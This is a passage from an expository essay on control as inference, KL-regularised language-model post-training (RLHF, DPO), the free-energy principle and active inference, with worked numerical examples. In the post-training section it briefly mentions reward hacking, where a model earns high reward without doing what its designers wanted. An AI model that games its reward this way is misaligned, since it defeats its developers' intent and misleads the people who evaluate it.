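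An ordinary maximiser would go right and avoid the bad action, for a total of 0. The Boltzmann-rational agent of Skalse and colleagues, which chooses randomly with probabilities based on each action's value under the best policy, would go right 62% of the time. The agent that follows the inference would usually go left, because doing well in the right room requires departing from random choice, which is penalised.

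In logarithms, and with a temperature τ, the three steps become a *soft Bellman equation*. For actions with certain results and no discounting, it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = τ ln Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where π₀ is the default policy. The agent then chooses each action with probability π₀(a | s) exp((Q − V)/τ). The second line replaces the maximum over actions with the exponential certainty equivalent from risk-sensitive control, taken over the agent's own actions, with β = 1/τ. As τ approaches 0, it approaches the ordinary maximum. When τ is very large, it approaches the average under the default policy. At τ = 0.1, the agent enters the right room 99% of the time.

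This policy maximises the expected return minus τ times the total divergence from the default policy. If the default is to choose uniformly at random, the divergence penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, and the method is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine points out that the randomness gives a learner a natural way to explore. The drawback is that the scale of the rewards matters, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational agent, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

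### Treating luck as controllable

Conditioning on success works badly when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can accept a reward of −1 or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and −10. The gamble is far worse on average, at −5. But its probability of being "optimal" is ½ × 1 + ½ × exp(−10) ≈ 0.50, while that of the certain −1 is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. Conditioning on success therefore gives the gamble a probability of 58%. Lowering the temperature raises this probability, to above 99.9% at τ = 0.1.

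The problem comes from asking what probably happened given that the agent did well. If we learn that someone took the gamble and did well, we conclude that they were lucky, and the same reasoning makes the good result almost certain in this calculation. In the soft Bellman equation, the value of the next state enters as ln E[exp V(s′)], which depends mostly on the best possibilities. Levine attributes the resulting risk-seeking to an assumption that the agent can influence chance events as well as its own actions.

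Levine's remedy is *variational inference*, which looks for the closest approximation to a distribution within a restricted family. Here the family contains only histories with the true transition probabilities, so the policy is the only thing that can vary. The equation for Q then uses the ordinary average,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

and the agent takes the gamble only 1.8% of the time. Strictly speaking, the policy no longer answers the original question about what the agent probably did. It maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of success. In this example the bound reaches −1.68 and the true value is −0.83, a gap that comes from luck the agent cannot arrange. Control is therefore exactly the same as inference only when actions have certain results.

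In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) make the choice adjustable by giving chance events an inverse temperature separate from the agent's. If it is positive, the agent treats the environment's moves as if they were its own, as in the faulty version above. If it is near zero, the agent uses ordinary expected utility. If it is negative, the agent plans as if the environment were an opponent, as in risk-sensitive control.

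### Effort as a departure from passive dynamics

In some problems the agent can influence the chances, but doing so adds to its cost. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, begins with the system's *passive dynamics*, meaning how it moves by chance when nobody controls it. The agent chooses new transition probabilities, and its cost is the divergence between these and the passive ones, plus a cost for the state it is in. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without the divergence term, the agent would move to the lowest-cost state with certainty. Todorov also forbids transitions that the passive dynamics could never produce, so the agent cannot jump straight to its goal.

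In Todorov's simplest example, a coin costs 1 when it lands heads and the agent can bias it. The best chance of heads is 0.27:

| Chance of heads | Expected state cost | Price of the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

This way of charging for control makes large problems much easier. If J(s) is the cost-to-go, define the *desirability* of a state as D(s) = exp(−J(s)). The best transition probabilities are proportional to p(s′ | s)D(s′), where p is the passive dynamics, so there is no need to search over actions. Substituting them into the Bellman equation gives

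D(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) D(s′),

where c(s) is the cost of the state. The minimum has disappeared and the equation is linear, so a computer can find every desirability by solving one system of linear equations. The equation is also linear for tasks of fixed length and for long-run averages, but not for discounted costs.

Todorov tested the method on a map of 190,914 internet routers. It found the shortest routes to a destination in about a fifth of the time ordinary dynamic programming took, and rounding the results down gave the exact lengths. Many problems do not have this form. For one of them, a machine-repair problem with ordinary actions, Todorov built a linear approximation. The resulting policy had a cost 0.9% above that of the best policy, compared with 64% for random actions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same mathematics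 to model planning in the brain. On decision trees seven levels deep with random costs, the model came close to the lowest possible average cost using one fixed default policy.

Kappen's *An introduction to stochastic control theory, path integrals and reinforcement learning* covers systems that move continuously. The control u and random noise both push the state. The noise has variance ν per unit of time, and the control has a quadratic cost of ½Ru². The control shifts the distribution of the system's next position, and over a short time the resulting divergence from the uncontrolled distribution is u²/(2ν) per unit of time. The control cost therefore equals this divergence multiplied by νR. That product acts as the temperature, so the engineer does not have to choose a temperature once the noise and the control cost are known.

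The cost-to-go is then

J(x) = −νR ln E[exp(−C/(νR))],

where C is the cost of the states along a path and the average covers paths of the *uncontrolled* system. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. An engineer can estimate it by letting a simulated system drift many times and recording the costs, although this is inefficient if the system rarely drifts anywhere good.

Kappen gives an example in which noise changes the best plan. A system must end at either −1 or +1. With ν = 1, a position of 0.5 and 2 units of time left, the best control is −0.13, which pushes the system towards the middle. Noise may still carry it to either target, so choosing one now would waste effort. With half a unit of time left, the best control from the same position is 0.52, towards +1. Without noise, the controller would head for +1 from the start.

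The method requires noise and control to act through the same channel. It applies to heating a room, for example, because a heater and a draught both change the temperature. Levine's variational version is the right one for cases where the method doesn't apply, such as a fair lottery, whose outcome a gambler cannot bias.

### Information as a cost of thinking

The divergence can also stand for the effort of making a decision. Ortega and Braun assume that an agent's utility gains depend only on its choice probabilities, that gains add up over successive choices, and that more probable choices have higher utility. Probabilities of successive choices multiply, and the logarithm is the only continuous function that turns products into sums, so a utility gain must be τ ln P. From this they derive an agent that starts with default probabilities P₀ and maximises

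expected utility − τD(P‖P₀).

Its best policy has probabilities proportional to P₀ exp(U/τ), the same form as in control as inference. The argument is a limited objection to ordinary expected utility theory, because the first assumption rules out a maximiser, whose choice probabilities do not reflect the size of the utilities.

Ortega and Braun motivate the cost with physics. Compressing a gas particle's box to a fraction p of its volume takes work proportional to −ln p, and storing the corresponding information in the particle's position would take the same work. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues derive the same cost from search. If one option in eight is acceptable and the agent draws options at random, it needs eight draws on average. They set the cost at the logarithm of this number, which is 3 bits.

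They also describe a simple procedure that produces the best policy. The agent draws an option from its default probabilities, accepts it with probability exp((U − U\*)/τ), where U\* is the highest possible utility, and otherwise draws again. With τ = 1, it accepts our three outcomes with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. It needs two draws on average, and its final choices have probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. At τ = 0.5 it needs 2.6 draws, and its expected utility rises from 1.58 to 1.85. The number of draws depends on the proportion of good options, so a million options need no more draws than three if that proportion is the same.

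In Ortega and colleagues' account, an agent tries to maximise utility until it runs out of resources, and to an outside observer its behaviour looks like a trade-off between utility and thinking. They argue that if the agent instead subtracted a penalty for thinking from its utility and maximised the result, it would face a new and usually harder problem, which would itself take thought, and so on without end.

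The logarithm is the weakest part of the theory as an account of real effort. If each draw takes a second, doubling the number of draws doubles the time, but under the theory it always adds just one bit. Ortega and colleagues also assume that one temperature can summarise limits on time, memory and energy, which is convenient but hard to check.

### Rewards from the probabilities of language models

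A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it is a policy with a natural default: its own behaviour before further training. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − τD(π‖π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. (The field usually writes β for τ.) The reference in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it imitates example answers. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), staying close to the reference helps prevent a loss of fluency and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

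The best policy has the familiar form, π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)/Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ ln[π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + τ ln Z(x).

Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and τ = 0.5. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The scaled log-ratios are −0.41 and 0.59, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. The constant τ ln Z(x) is 0.41 for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared.

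Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this cancellation. It avoids training a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains, DPO treats the language model's own log-ratio as an implicit reward. Training adjusts the model until differences in this reward fit people's choices. A difference of 1 means people prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time.

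The log-ratio also splits into one term for each token, the word or part of a word that the model adds at each step. *Se-DPO* treats each term as a reward for that token. By the soft Bellman equation, the term equals

r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s is the text so far and s′ is the text with the token added. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential. The intermediate values cancel over a whole response, so the total is right apart from a constant for the prompt, but a single token's term can be large even when the token earns no reward itself.

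Developers use these terms to judge intermediate steps without human labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn only from whether whole answers are correct and then score each step by its log-ratio. It warns that training fits only the total for a complete answer, while the scores apply to unfinished ones. *VIMPO* (2026) replaces a separately trained value function with the sum of log-ratios, which it trains to follow the final reward.

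When a model only writes text, the next state is certain, but when it acts as an agent, a website or program may respond unpredictably. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the intermediate values then no longer cancel, so the log-ratios do not add up to the exact reward. Suppose an agent requests a file from a server that works half the time, and gets a reward of 1 if the file arrives. If nothing the agent writes can change those odds, training leaves its probabilities unchanged, and the log-ratio is 0 whether the file arrives or not. The log-ratio reflects how the agent's choices changed its expected reward and leaves out the part of the reward that came from luck.

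Recovering a reward this way also assumes that training included the divergence term and reached the best policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) states the goal as expected reward alone and uses the pretrained model only as the starting point, so there is no temperature to multiply the log-ratio by. A model that fully achieved this goal would never give a response that earned less than the maximum reward. The log-ratio of every such response would therefore be minus infinity, however small the shortfall. If training stopped earlier, the log-ratios would be finite, but they would depend on how long training lasted as well as on the reward.

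## Can a self-organising system's goal be read from the states it occupies?

A probability distribution that represents a utility function describes what an agent wants, which may differ greatly from what happens to it. The free-energy principle instead uses the distribution of states a system actually occupies. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and Friston later extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. Such a system spends nearly all its time in a small share of its possible states; a fish, for example, stays in water. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) argue that the log-probability of a state is what reinforcement learning and control theory call its value. If so, an observer could infer a system's goal from a record of how much time it spends in each state.

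The *stationary density* is the long-run distribution of a noisy system over its states. Here, the value of a state is the logarithm of its stationary density, which is the negative of its surprisal. Random disturbances tend to spread a system over more and more states, so Friston and Ao infer that an agent that lasts must counteract this spread and keep its average surprisal low. They also define an agent by its density, so a body whose temperature leaves the usual range becomes a different thing, and usually dies.

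### A cost that nobody wrote down

Suppose a room's deviation from 20 °C, x, follows

dx = −kx dt + σ dW.

In each short time dt, the temperature moves back towards 20 °C in proportion to its deviation, and draughts add a random push with a variance of σ² dt. In the long run x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ²/(2k). With k = 0.5 per hour and σ² = 1, the variance is 1 and the surprisal is

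0.92 + x²/2.

It is 0.92 at 20 °C and 2.92 at 22 °C. This is a quadratic cost like Kalman's, although no engineer chose it.

Value is minus the expected future cost, so the cost per hour in a state equals the rate at which value is expected to rise from there. Friston and Ao use this relation to recover a running cost from a system's motion. For the room, the running cost is k(x² − 1), which is −0.5 per hour at 20 °C and 1.5 per hour at 22 °C.

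We can check the method on a device whose cost function we know. Kalman's controller for the room gave ẋ = −1.25x and a cost-to-go of 0.5x². The table covers this controller and the gentler one, whose cost function weights effort four times as heavily, both with noise added and constants omitted.

| Weight on effort | Noise σ² | Designer's cost-to-go | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50x² | 0.50x² |
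| 1 | 5 | 0.50x² | 0.25x² |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.61x² | 0.36x² |

The surprisal and the cost-to-go agree in the first row only because of the noise level. Stronger draughts flatten the surprisal but add only a constant to the cost-to-go. A heavier penalty on effort raises the cost-to-go of a deviation, but it also makes deviations more common and therefore less surprising. Friston and Ao acknowledge that optimal control derives the policy from value, whereas they derive value from the policy. The table shows that the two approaches can also give different numbers.

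The surprisal also depends on the scale of measurement. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.59 to every surprisal, which leaves their order unchanged, but a nonlinear change of scale can move the peak of the density. Suppose the natural logarithm of people's wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the median wealth is 1,000 ducats. The density peaks at 1,000 ducats on a logarithmic scale and at 368 ducats on an ordinary one. An observer who took the peak to be the most valued wealth would have to choose a scale first.

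### Climbing and circulating

For any system of this kind, the average motion f splits into two parts:

f = Γ∇V + Q∇V, where V = ln p.

Here p is the stationary density and ∇V points in the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. Γ is half the variance of the noise per unit of time, and Q is a matrix that turns ∇V sideways, along a contour of equal probability. The first part climbs towards more probable states and exactly offsets the spreading effect of the noise. The second part circulates. As *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) puts it in a recent restatement, circulation moves probability around without changing the density. (If Γ or Q varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.)

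The room has only one variable, so its state cannot circulate, but its density still doesn't determine how strongly the temperature is regulated. With k = 5 and σ² = 10, the variance is again 1 and every surprisal is the same as before. If someone opens the oven and the room reaches 22 °C, the average deviation an hour later is 1.2 degrees with k = 0.5 and 0.01 degrees with k = 5. An observer who took one reading a day could not tell the two rooms apart.

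The density does not even show whether anything is regulating the temperature. In an unheated room whose surroundings stay at 20 °C, the temperature follows the same equation, with k as the rate at which heat leaks through the walls.

To see circulation, add the radiator's deviation from its usual temperature, y, in units that give it a variance of 1:

dx = (−0.5x + ωy) dt + dW₁

dy = (−0.5y − ωx) dt + dW₂.

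A hot radiator warms the room, and a warm room turns the radiator down. The number ω sets the strength of both effects. For every ω, x and y are independent and have the same bell curves. With ω = 0, the radiator and the room do not affect each other. With ω = 3, their temperatures go through a full cycle about every two hours. In that case, a room that starts at 22 °C with the radiator at its usual temperature overshoots, on average, to 18.8 °C an hour later. The density does not include the circulating part, which contains the whole feedback loop.

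Friston and Ao accept that value alone does not determine how a system moves, and use this as an argument against optimal control. They say that optimal control's cost functions can describe only agents that settle at a fixed point, "agents who would optimally do nothing". This claim is too strong for reinforcement learning in general, because the best policy in Sutton and Barto's exercise with two routes goes round a loop for ever. A reinforcement learning problem specifies the environment's dynamics separately from the reward, and the dynamics can produce circulation. An observer who has only the stationary density does not have those dynamics.

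### The boundary and the bound

To speak of a system's own states, we need a boundary. The principle uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of states b that makes the internal states μ and the external states η independent of each other once b is known:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influences inwards, and active states, which carry them outwards. Friston and Ao suggest that in a single cell, receptors and ion channels are sensory and the molecules that transport substances across the surface are active. In the room device, the thermometer reading is sensory, the valve position is active, the circuit is internal and the air is external.

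An agent has access only to its sensory states, so Friston and Ao have it minimise the surprisal of those states rather than of external ones. This works if sensations correspond one to one with external states and are equally sensitive to all of them. A thermometer that sticks at 25 °C would break this correspondence, because its reading would be equally unsurprising in a warm room and in a burning one.

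Even sensory surprisal can be hard to compute, because it requires adding up every possible hidden cause of a sensation. *Variational free energy* is an upper bound that avoids the sum. If s is the sensation, h its hidden cause and q(h) the agent's current belief about the cause, then

F = −ln p(s) + D(q(h) ‖ p(h | s)).

The divergence D is never negative, so F is never below the surprisal. F also equals the average of ln q(h) − ln p(s, h) under q, which the agent can calculate from its own model. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that F is called "free energy" by analogy and is not a physical free energy.

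Suppose a window is open 10% of the time, and a thermometer reads "cold" with a probability of 80% when it is open and 10% when it is shut. A cold reading then has a probability of 0.17 and a surprisal of 1.77, and the correct belief after seeing it is a 47% chance that the window is open. A device that keeps its belief at 10% has a free energy of 2.09, which exceeds the surprisal by 0.32. Updating the belief removes this gap but leaves the surprisal at 1.77. To get below that, the device has to act, for example by shutting the window, which makes a reading that is not cold more likely. Such a reading has a surprisal of only 0.19. The free energy principle describes perception as lowering free energy by updating beliefs, and action as lowering it by changing the readings.

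In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) also concludes that we can interpret the internal states of every "thing" with a blanket and a stationary density, from cells to brains, as representing its external states. Most of the technical criticism concerns this step.

### The charge of circularity

In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Rick Adams and Read Montague argue that reward-based explanations are circular, because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever function describes optimal behaviour. They add that it would be hard to write down a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. They replace reward with prior beliefs about the states the agent will occupy, and explain those beliefs by slower processes, such as learning and natural selection, that favour models that predict sensations well.

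The charge is fair when an observer infers a value function from behaviour and then uses it to explain the same behaviour. It does not apply to Kalman's engineer, who chooses the weights first and derives the controller from them, or to a theory that predicts something new. Friston and Ao themselves report that theorists used reward learning to predict that activity in the brain's value system would dip at the moment an expected reward failed to arrive, and that experiments later confirmed this.

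Log-probability is open to the same charge. The room is usually near 20 °C because temperatures near 20 °C have a low surprisal, and they have a low surprisal because the room is usually there. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) largely concede this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, calling the principle "(almost) tautological" and saying that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable. They ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many biologists ask what things must do in order to exist. They compare the principle to that of least action, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate where a particular ball will go. Similarly, a researcher who specifies a model of how a system's sensations arise gets predictions that can fail.

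That is a reasonable defence, but a reward theorist can use it too. The claim that every agent maximises some reward is unfalsifiable, but a particular reward function makes testable predictions. Natural selection could explain an inherited reward function as easily as an inherited belief.

A simulation by Friston and Ao shows how similar the two positions are in practice. A car must park partway up a hill too steep for its engine, so it first has to back away and gather speed. The simulated driver expects to gain speed everywhere except near the target, where it expects heavy friction, and its actions make these expectations come true. It reaches the target without trial-and-error learning. But Friston and Ao derived the expectations from a cost function they wrote, which is positive everywhere except at the target.

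### Common states and good states

If a state's value is the log-probability that the system occupies it, a common misfortune has a high value. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness is in pain on 25 days out of 30. Her surprisal, or negative log-probability, is 0.18 for pain and 1.79 for freedom from pain. This definition therefore makes pain the more valuable state by 1.61, even though she takes medicine to avoid it.

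*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) raises the same problem with the example of someone born into poverty, who will probably lack basic goods. It also describes the usual answer, that evolution has given us the *belief* that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent a lot of time in them were less likely to reproduce. On this view, the patient's body "expects" health, however rarely she has it. Friston and Ao could add that their density covers innumerable copies of the same agent, most of whom would be healthy.

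With this answer, an observer can no longer read a goal from the states that a particular system occupies. The observer needs the history of a species, or has to decide which people count as copies of the patient. If the copies are people with the same illness, pain is common again. The evolutionary answer also fits some states badly. Our ancestors were often hungry and spent very little time mating, yet animals avoid hunger and seek mates. A defender can reply that the relevant beliefs concern sequences of states, such as eating soon after becoming hungry, but counting the time spent in each state does not reveal them.

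A similar problem affects devices that are too weak for their task. Suppose a cold spell lowers the outside temperature by 10 degrees, and Kalman's device still corrects by half of x, the room's deviation from 20 °C. The room then settles where −0.75(x + 10) − 0.5x = 0, which gives x = −6. The density therefore peaks at 14 °C, and an observer who took the peak for the goal would be wrong by six degrees. To find the goal, the observer would have to see what the valve does at different temperatures.

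### The dark room

Critics have also asked why, if animals minimise surprisal, they do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it is hard to predict.

The standard reply is that surprisal depends on the kind of agent. Friston and Ao warn against confusing the entropy of a system's states with their average surprisal given the kind of agent it is. A fish lying still on a table is in a very predictable state, but that state is highly improbable for a fish. An animal that needs food and light would find a permanently dark room surprising.

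The reply keeps the animal out of the dark, but it does not by itself produce a normal life. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.7 in any hour and darkness 0.3:

| Behaviour | Average surprisal per hour |
|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 1.20 |
| In the light 70% of the time | 0.61 |
| Always in the light | 0.36 |

An agent that minimised surprisal under this model would never leave the light, just as the maximiser in the previous section never took its second-best outcome. To describe an animal that sleeps at night, the model must include the order of events, so that light becomes improbable after a long day. Planning by expected free energy gives the agent another reason to leave the light, because it favours actions that are expected to provide information.

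The original problem returns if expectations can be learned. An animal shut in the dark for long enough might come to give darkness a probability of 0.99, after which an hour of it has a surprisal of only 0.01. The defender has to say that some expectations, such as those about food and body temperature, resist learning because evolution fixed them. That is plausible for animals, but it also means that these expectations play the same role as a reward function in reinforcement learning.

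### Technical critiques and replies

Friston's original argument began with a causal boundary, in which internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket. Later versions used the statistical boundary defined above. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither kind of boundary implies the other. The room shows why in both directions. If the thermometer is noisy and the circuit stores an average of recent readings, that average gives more information about the air than the current reading does, even though the circuit and the air influence each other only through the thermometer and the valve. With ω = 3, the room and the radiator are statistically independent at any moment, although each drives the other.

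Biehl and colleagues examined the original claim that internal and active states move as if they were lowering a free energy, and gave a counterexample that satisfies both definitions of the boundary. They also found a gap in the step from this claim to Bayesian inference. The argument shows at most that the divergence between the belief and the correct belief has zero gradient, which would also be true if the divergence stayed at 0.32 and the belief were therefore wrong. Some later versions assume that no circulation crosses between certain groups of states. Combined with the causal boundary, this assumption stops sensory states from directly influencing internal states, and active states from directly influencing external ones, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" hard to justify. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these problems can be fixed. Their critique does not affect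 work that simply assumes an agent that minimises free energy.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the assumptions on weakly connected linear systems, the simplest that could satisfy them. The statistical boundary held approximately when the connections were very weak, but generally failed at the next level of precision. Removing the circulation between groups required each group to affect its neighbours exactly as they affected it. Living things rarely have this symmetry. A cell membrane, for instance, acts differently on its two sides.

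Aguilera and colleagues also objected that the derivation wrongly equates the average rate of change with the rate of change of an average. When the room is at 22 °C and ω = 3, the radiator's temperature is falling by 6 units an hour on average. Yet the best guess of the radiator's temperature, given only the room's, is always its usual temperature, so the guess does not change. The derivation excludes circulation of this kind, but they found that even without it, when connections are weak, the average flow is zero while the most likely external state keeps moving. They compare the principle to the statement that a population maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next.

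Defenders of the principle accepted part of this critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, credit it with clarifying the theory's scope but say it misinterprets surprisal, free energy and their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds the critique's derivations on two main points largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version based on paths (whole histories) would avoid the problems.

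Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, likewise argues that the boundary should be a blanket over paths. This solves the noisy thermometer problem, because someone who has the full record of readings and valve positions learns nothing about the air from the circuit's average. Da Costa adds that a system with a blanket over paths often also has one over states. It is still a conjecture, with partial proofs, that this holds in general for large, sufficiently nonlinear systems. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), using paths also removes the need to assume a steady state and allows for objects whose boundaries move.

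Paths also provide more information about regulation than occupancy does. Compared with drifting back at the average rate, staying at 22 °C for an hour adds 0.5 to the surprisal of the path when k = 0.5 and σ² = 1, and 5 when k = 5 and σ² = 10. Path probabilities therefore distinguish the two rooms, which occupancy could not. However, Friston and colleagues note that the most probable path is the one the system would follow without noise. Path probabilities thus describe how the system moves, but they do not separate the heater's contribution to k from that of the leak through the walls.

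### Boundaries in models and in the world

In Judea Pearl's original sense, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables in a statistical model that, once known, make the rest irrelevant to predicting it. The blanket can change when a modeller includes different variables. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that writers on the free energy principle confuse this statistical blanket with a boundary that controls how things in the world affect each other. The blanket that worked for the noisy thermometer was a record of past readings, which is not part of the device as its plastic case is. Raja and colleagues argued that a researcher can draw a blanket around almost any system after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference.

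A test from October 2026 suggests that the choice of boundary matters a great deal. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured how much can be inferred about the concentration just outside a spot from the concentration inside it. The result is given in nats, a unit of information, and is zero when the two concentrations are independent.

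| What the observer already knows | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge | 0.130 |
| The concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow made the inside and the outside *more* dependent. Pearson explains that diffusion depends on the difference between the two sides. Similarly, someone who knows how fast heat flows through a wall can work out the temperature on one side from the temperature on the other.

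A band of surrounding fluid about as wide as a spot's radius did work as a blanket, cutting the spot's dependence on the region beyond it from 0.173 to 0.005 or less. But a slightly thinner band worked equally well around discs of fluid that contained no spot, so the separation came from the short reach of diffusion, not from anything lifelike about the spots. Pearson tested only a few possible boundaries, at single moments, so the result does not rule out a blanket defined over paths.

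Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as it might in an organism regulating itself, although the equations that drive the spots contain no beliefs or goals. The free energy was almost exactly equal to the surprisal of the flow across the spot's edge. It also closely followed the total rate of the chemical reaction inside the spot, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the inward flow.

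## Does active inference differ from maximising reward?

Active inference is a method for building and modelling agents, whereas the free-energy principle describes systems that already exist. The designer gives an agent a model of its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs by lowering variational free energy and chooses plans with low *expected free energy*. Its goal is a probability distribution over what it will observe, called its *prior preferences*, rather than a reward function. In many problems the agent behaves just as a reward maximiser would. The main difference is that it will give up some reward for information, even information it can never use.

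### From rewards to prior preferences

A designer who already has a reward function can convert it by the same formula that turns a utility into a probability. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give each state s the preference

C(s) = exp(r(s)/τ)/Z,

where r is the reward and τ is the temperature. As before, a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the best states, so the agent insists on them more strongly. Rewards add up over several steps, so the preferences multiply.

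So far only the name has changed, because τ ln C equals the reward plus a constant. Any difference in behaviour must come from how the agent uses the distribution.

### Expected free energy

Active inference papers often use the word "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions, which we will call a plan. Let q stand for the agent's predictions under a plan, s for the hidden states and o for the observations. The expected free energy of the plan is

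G = D(q(o) ‖ C(o)) + E[H(p(o | s))].

The first term, the *risk*, is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second, the *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty about the observation when the state is known. An equivalent form is

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))].

The first average is the expected log-preference. The second is the *information gain*, or how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs about the state. Both have minus signs, so an agent that minimises G seeks preferred observations and informative ones. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal.

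Suppose a device assigns a 50% probability to a window being open. It can leave a window sensor off, which gives a blank reading, or switch it on, which gives a reading of "open" or "shut". All three readings are equally preferred, so each has a preference of 1/3 and a log-preference of −1.10. A working sensor shows whether the window is open, which provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. A broken sensor gives a random reading.

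| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected log-preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sensor off | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Use a working sensor | 0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Use a broken sensor | 0.41 | 0.69 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The device uses the working sensor and is indifferent between the other two plans.

### What the information is worth

A reward maximiser would value the reading only for the reward it later brings. Suppose the device must choose a heater setting, and receives a reward of 1 if the setting suits the window and 0 if it does not. Guessing earns 0.5 on average and knowing earns 1, so the reading is worth 0.5. If none of the device's actions depend on the window, the reading is worth nothing.

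The active inference agent values the reading at 0.69 nats in both cases. Dividing rewards by the temperature τ makes one nat worth τ units of reward, so the agent would give up as much as 0.69 units of reward for the answer at τ = 1, but only 0.069 at τ = 0.1.

People also seem to seek information and keep their options open. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments on this behaviour as evidence that humans do not purely maximise reward. They add that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so we cannot tell from exploration alone which quantity a person is maximising.

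An active inference agent can also give up reward for a less predictable outcome. When it sees every state directly, there is no ambiguity, and G is just the divergence between predicted and preferred states. The agent then matches its predicted distribution of states to its preferred one, as in control as inference. Suppose it can take a certain reward of 1 or a fair coin flip between two states, each with a reward of 0.5. At τ = 1, leaving out a shared constant, the certain reward scores −1 and the coin flip scores −0.5 − 0.69 = −1.19, where 0.69 is the entropy of the flip. The agent chooses the option with the lower score, so it gives up half its reward. Da Costa and colleagues describe this preference for varied futures as keeping options open, but here the coin determines the state and the agent gains no options.

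The agent is indifferent between the two outcomes of a coin toss but strictly prefers the toss to getting either outcome for certain. This preference violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, so no utility function over the final states can reproduce it.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues proved that active inference and reward maximisation agree as the temperature approaches 0. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, where the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. If the agent cannot see the state directly, it must also form its beliefs by exact inference. In the limit, the agent's preferences fall entirely on the states with the highest reward, and the weight on information relative to reward falls to zero. Expected free energy then only breaks ties between plans with equal reward,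 favouring those with more varied futures and less ambiguous observations.

The standard version of active inference reaches the best policy in this limit only when it plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it scores fixed plans without accounting for its ability to adapt to what it observes. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route with an obstacle in either its left or its right passage. Suppose each is equally likely, the agent sees the obstacle on arrival, and getting through earns 10, while a safe route earns 6. The plans "short route, then left" and "short route, then right" each earn 5 on average, so the standard agent takes the safe route. An agent that planned to choose a passage after seeing the obstacle would take the short route and earn 10. Replanning after every step does not help, because the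 standard agent's mistake is choosing the safe route at the first step.

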